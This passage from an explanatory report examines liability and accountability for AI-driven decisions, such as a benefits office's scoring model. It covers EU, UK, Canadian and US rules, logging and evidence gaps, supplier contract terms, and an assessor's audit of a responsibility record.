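| The user ignored a clear warning, and the court reduces the claim by a fifth | 24,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |

A clause in the app's terms of use excluding liability would not affect her claim, and the app company could not pay her less by arguing that her doctor was also careless.

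The directive narrows Matthias's responsibility gap for machines that keep learning. A court must consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety, and a manufacturer that still controls the software cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. It can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. The executive in Matthias's example would get no compensation for the missed meeting in any case, because the directive covers only certain kinds of damage.

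### Why a stopped benefit may fall outside

The directive covers death, personal injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It also covers financial losses that result from such damage, like the insulin user's lost earnings. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) confirms that the directive does not cover pure economic loss, which is financial loss without any such damage. The farm worker therefore could not use it to recover her June payment or her late-rent charges.

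She might have a claim if the stopped payment caused a medically recognised psychological illness, because the directive treats that as personal injury. But she would have to persuade a court that misjudging benefit claims makes a program unsafe, a word that fits a dosing app more naturally. An office that built its own model might also fall outside the directive, because the first use of a product counts as putting it into service only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity.

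Her main remedy is still an appeal against the office's decision. She could also sue under national law if it recognises a claim for careless administration, but she would usually have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU has made it easier for people injured by software to obtain evidence, but has dropped a similar plan for many people who lose only money.

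### Rules outside the EU

The United Kingdom may follow the EU in extending strict product liability to software. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, concluded that strict product liability currently covers AI mostly when it is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. An employer can still be liable if an employee uses AI carelessly. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on extending strict liability to software and AI systems. The commission also proposes presuming that a product is defective when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, according to its *Product liability* page. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to make its final recommendations late that year. None of its main proposals would extend liability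 to lost benefit payments.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, comes closer to the assignment in the benefits example. It gives most duties to a particular senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. Before using a system, a department must rate its likely impact on a four-level scale, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision. The directive also requires departments that license commercial software to keep the right to access and test it.

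California's rules on automated decision-making technology, adopted in 2025, define human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A reviewer who had the authority but never opened the file would not meet this definition. The rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits office, but their definition is still useful.

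Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft that would make developers liable for several kinds of harm, including financial harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). A deployer that substantially modified a system would count as a developer, and contracts could not unreasonably limit liability. Transformer reported in December 2026 that the SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Blackburn draft would come closer than the EU directive to covering a loss like the farm worker's.

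### The duty and the evidence

Legal duties are of limited use if the organisation that has them cannot find out what happened. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot and Ana Jankov point out that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, threshold or settings that shaped the result. If the supplier has since updated the model, the company may be unable to tell which version made a disputed decision.

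The problem grows with the number of companies involved. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on a hypothetical hiring system built around another company's general-purpose model. The hiring system's provider must show that it meets the AI Act, but some of the information it needs belongs to the model's developer. If the provider cannot get that information, the employer will struggle to oversee the system, and applicants may suffer. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) similarly observes that real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's fixed roles.

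| Task | Who must do it | Evidence needed | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the benefits model | The office | Error rates for each version | The supplier |
| Defend a stopped payment on appeal | The office | Inputs and their dates, score, threshold, what the reviewer saw | The supplier and the office, in separate logs |
| Show that the system meets the AI Act | The supplier | Tests of any model or component it bought | The company that made it |
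| Prove that a product was defective | The injured person | Logs and test results | The manufacturer |

The AI Act addresses part of this. A provider and the companies that supply its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendment lets authorities fine those that do not. But the benefits office is a deployer, so it is not a party to that agreement. The European Commission text requires deployers to keep logs only when these are "under their control". If the supplier holds all the logs, the office may comply with that rule and still have none to show an appeal body.

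### What the contract should say

The office can get most of what it needs through its contract if it asks before buying. Once its payments depend on the model, it will have much less power to negotiate.

**Access to logs.** The supplier should send the office a record of every claim on the day it scores the claim, including the inputs and their dates, the score, the threshold and the model version. The office should add what its reviewer saw and decided. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. A benefits appeal can take longer than that, so the office should keep each record until the time for appeals and court claims has passed, then delete it because it contains personal data.

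The supplier should give at least 30 days' notice before it changes the model, the threshold or how it processes records. During that time the office can run its invented test cases and a month of old claims through the new version. The office should have the right to refuse the change, and to return to the earlier version if a fault appears later. Urgent security repairs may need shorter notice, but the office should still be able to test them afterwards.

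**Help with investigations.** The supplier should keep old versions working so that the office can rescore a disputed claim with one fact changed. It should name an engineer who will answer questions within, say, two working days, and it should preserve evidence as soon as the office reports a serious fault. Suppliers may object that this exposes trade secrets. The contract can limit access to the details, but it should let auditors, regulators and courts see them.

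**Compensation between the parties.** Suppose the supplier lowers the threshold from 70 to 60 without notice, and the office takes a month to find out. If the reviewer dismisses four out of five mistaken flags, the office stops 112 more valid claims and reviews 600 more files. At the costs used earlier, the damage is:

| Loss | Calculation | Euros |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to claimants | 112 × 300 | 33,600 |
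| Correcting the wrong decisions | 112 × 100 | 11,200 |
| Extra reviews | 600 × 15 | 9,000 |
| Total | | 53,800 |

The supplier might want to deduct 24,000 euros because the lower threshold also stopped 40 more wrong payments. The office should refuse this in advance, at least for the claimants' share, because a saving for the office does not compensate a claimant who could not pay her rent. The contract should also require the office to pass that share on to the claimants. Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to the fees it has received. If the limit here were 5,000 euros, the office would have to pay the remaining 48,800 itself.

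An agreement like this sets how the two organisations divide the cost between them. It cannot take away a claimant's rights or, except for rebranded systems, transfer a provider's duties under the AI Act to someone else.

### A one-page record

The law and the contract mostly name organisations, so the office also needs a record of the people responsible. The draft below uses job titles, but a real record should name each person and their deputy. The draft looks complete but contains several faults.

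| Stage | Who may change it | Who monitors it | Evidence kept | Who answers | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Minister, director | Director, yearly | Signed statement of purpose | Director | Director |
| What to predict | Analyst, with the director's approval | Analyst, yearly | Note on the chosen outcome and its weaknesses | Director | Director |
| Data | Data manager | Analyst, monthly | Source and date of each record | Data manager | Data manager |
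| Training | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier's test results | Supplier | Supplier |
| Threshold | Benefits manager | Analyst, monthly | Error rates at 60, 70 and 80, with reasons for the choice | Benefits manager | Benefits manager |
| Use | Supplier, data manager | Analyst, from the daily count of flags | Supplier's log, kept for six months | The office | Benefits manager |
| Review | Benefits manager, who sets time and targets | Second caseworker, from a monthly sample of flags | Reviewer's name and decision | Reviewer | Reviewer, for one case |
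| Appeal | Appeal body | Appeals officer, monthly | Appeal decisions | Appeals officer | Appeal body, for one case |

### How an assessor would find the faults

An assessor could start by trying to reconstruct one decision. Suppose she asks in February for everything about the farm worker's payment, which the office stopped in June. The supplier deleted its log in December, so the office can produce only the reviewer's name and the word "confirmed". *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, suggests questions for such a case, including what the reviewer saw, what score the system displayed and which version produced it, but the office cannot answer any of them.

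A single missing file might be bad luck, so she should also draw a random sample. If one record in ten is incomplete, a sample of 29 gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one incomplete record.

Next, she checks in each row whether the person who answers for a stage has the power to change it. The reviewer answers for every review, but the benefits manager sets the reviewer's targets and decides how many files the reviewer gets. In the training row, the supplier makes changes, checks them, answers for them and decides whether to stop, so people at the office might not learn that anything had changed. If "the office" answers for daily use, no particular person has to explain a failure.

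She also looks for work that isn't listed in any row. The second caseworker samples only flagged claims, so nobody looks for wrong payments among the claims the model didn't flag.

Finally, she tests the procedure for stopping the model. At six o'clock on a Friday evening, she tells the caseworker on duty to act as if the model had started flagging everyone with a child allowance. The benefits manager is on holiday and has no deputy. The caseworker calls the supplier, whose help desk opens at nine on Monday, 63 hours later. The office could have kept paying everyone without the supplier's help by ignoring the flags, if the record had given someone on duty the authority to do so.

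| Stage | Draft entry | Corrected entry |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Supplier monitors its own changes | Analyst tests each new version on old claims; data manager may refuse it |
| Use | Supplier keeps the log for six months | Office keeps its own copy until the time for appeals and claims has passed |
| Use | "The office" answers | Data manager answers, with a named deputy |
| Use | Only the benefits manager can stop it | Any caseworker on duty can suspend new stops; benefits manager decides when to restart |
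| Review | Second caseworker samples flags | Second caseworker samples flagged and unflagged claims |
| Review | Name and decision kept | Score, record dates, model version, time spent and reasons kept as well |
| Review | Reviewer answers for everything | Reviewer answers for her judgement of each file; benefits manager answers for her workload and targets |

The assessor should then repeat the tests, because the corrected record still only describes what people are supposed to do. If the office can reconstruct a decision from eight months ago and a caseworker can suspend new stops on a Friday evening, the assessor has much better evidence that the arrangement works.
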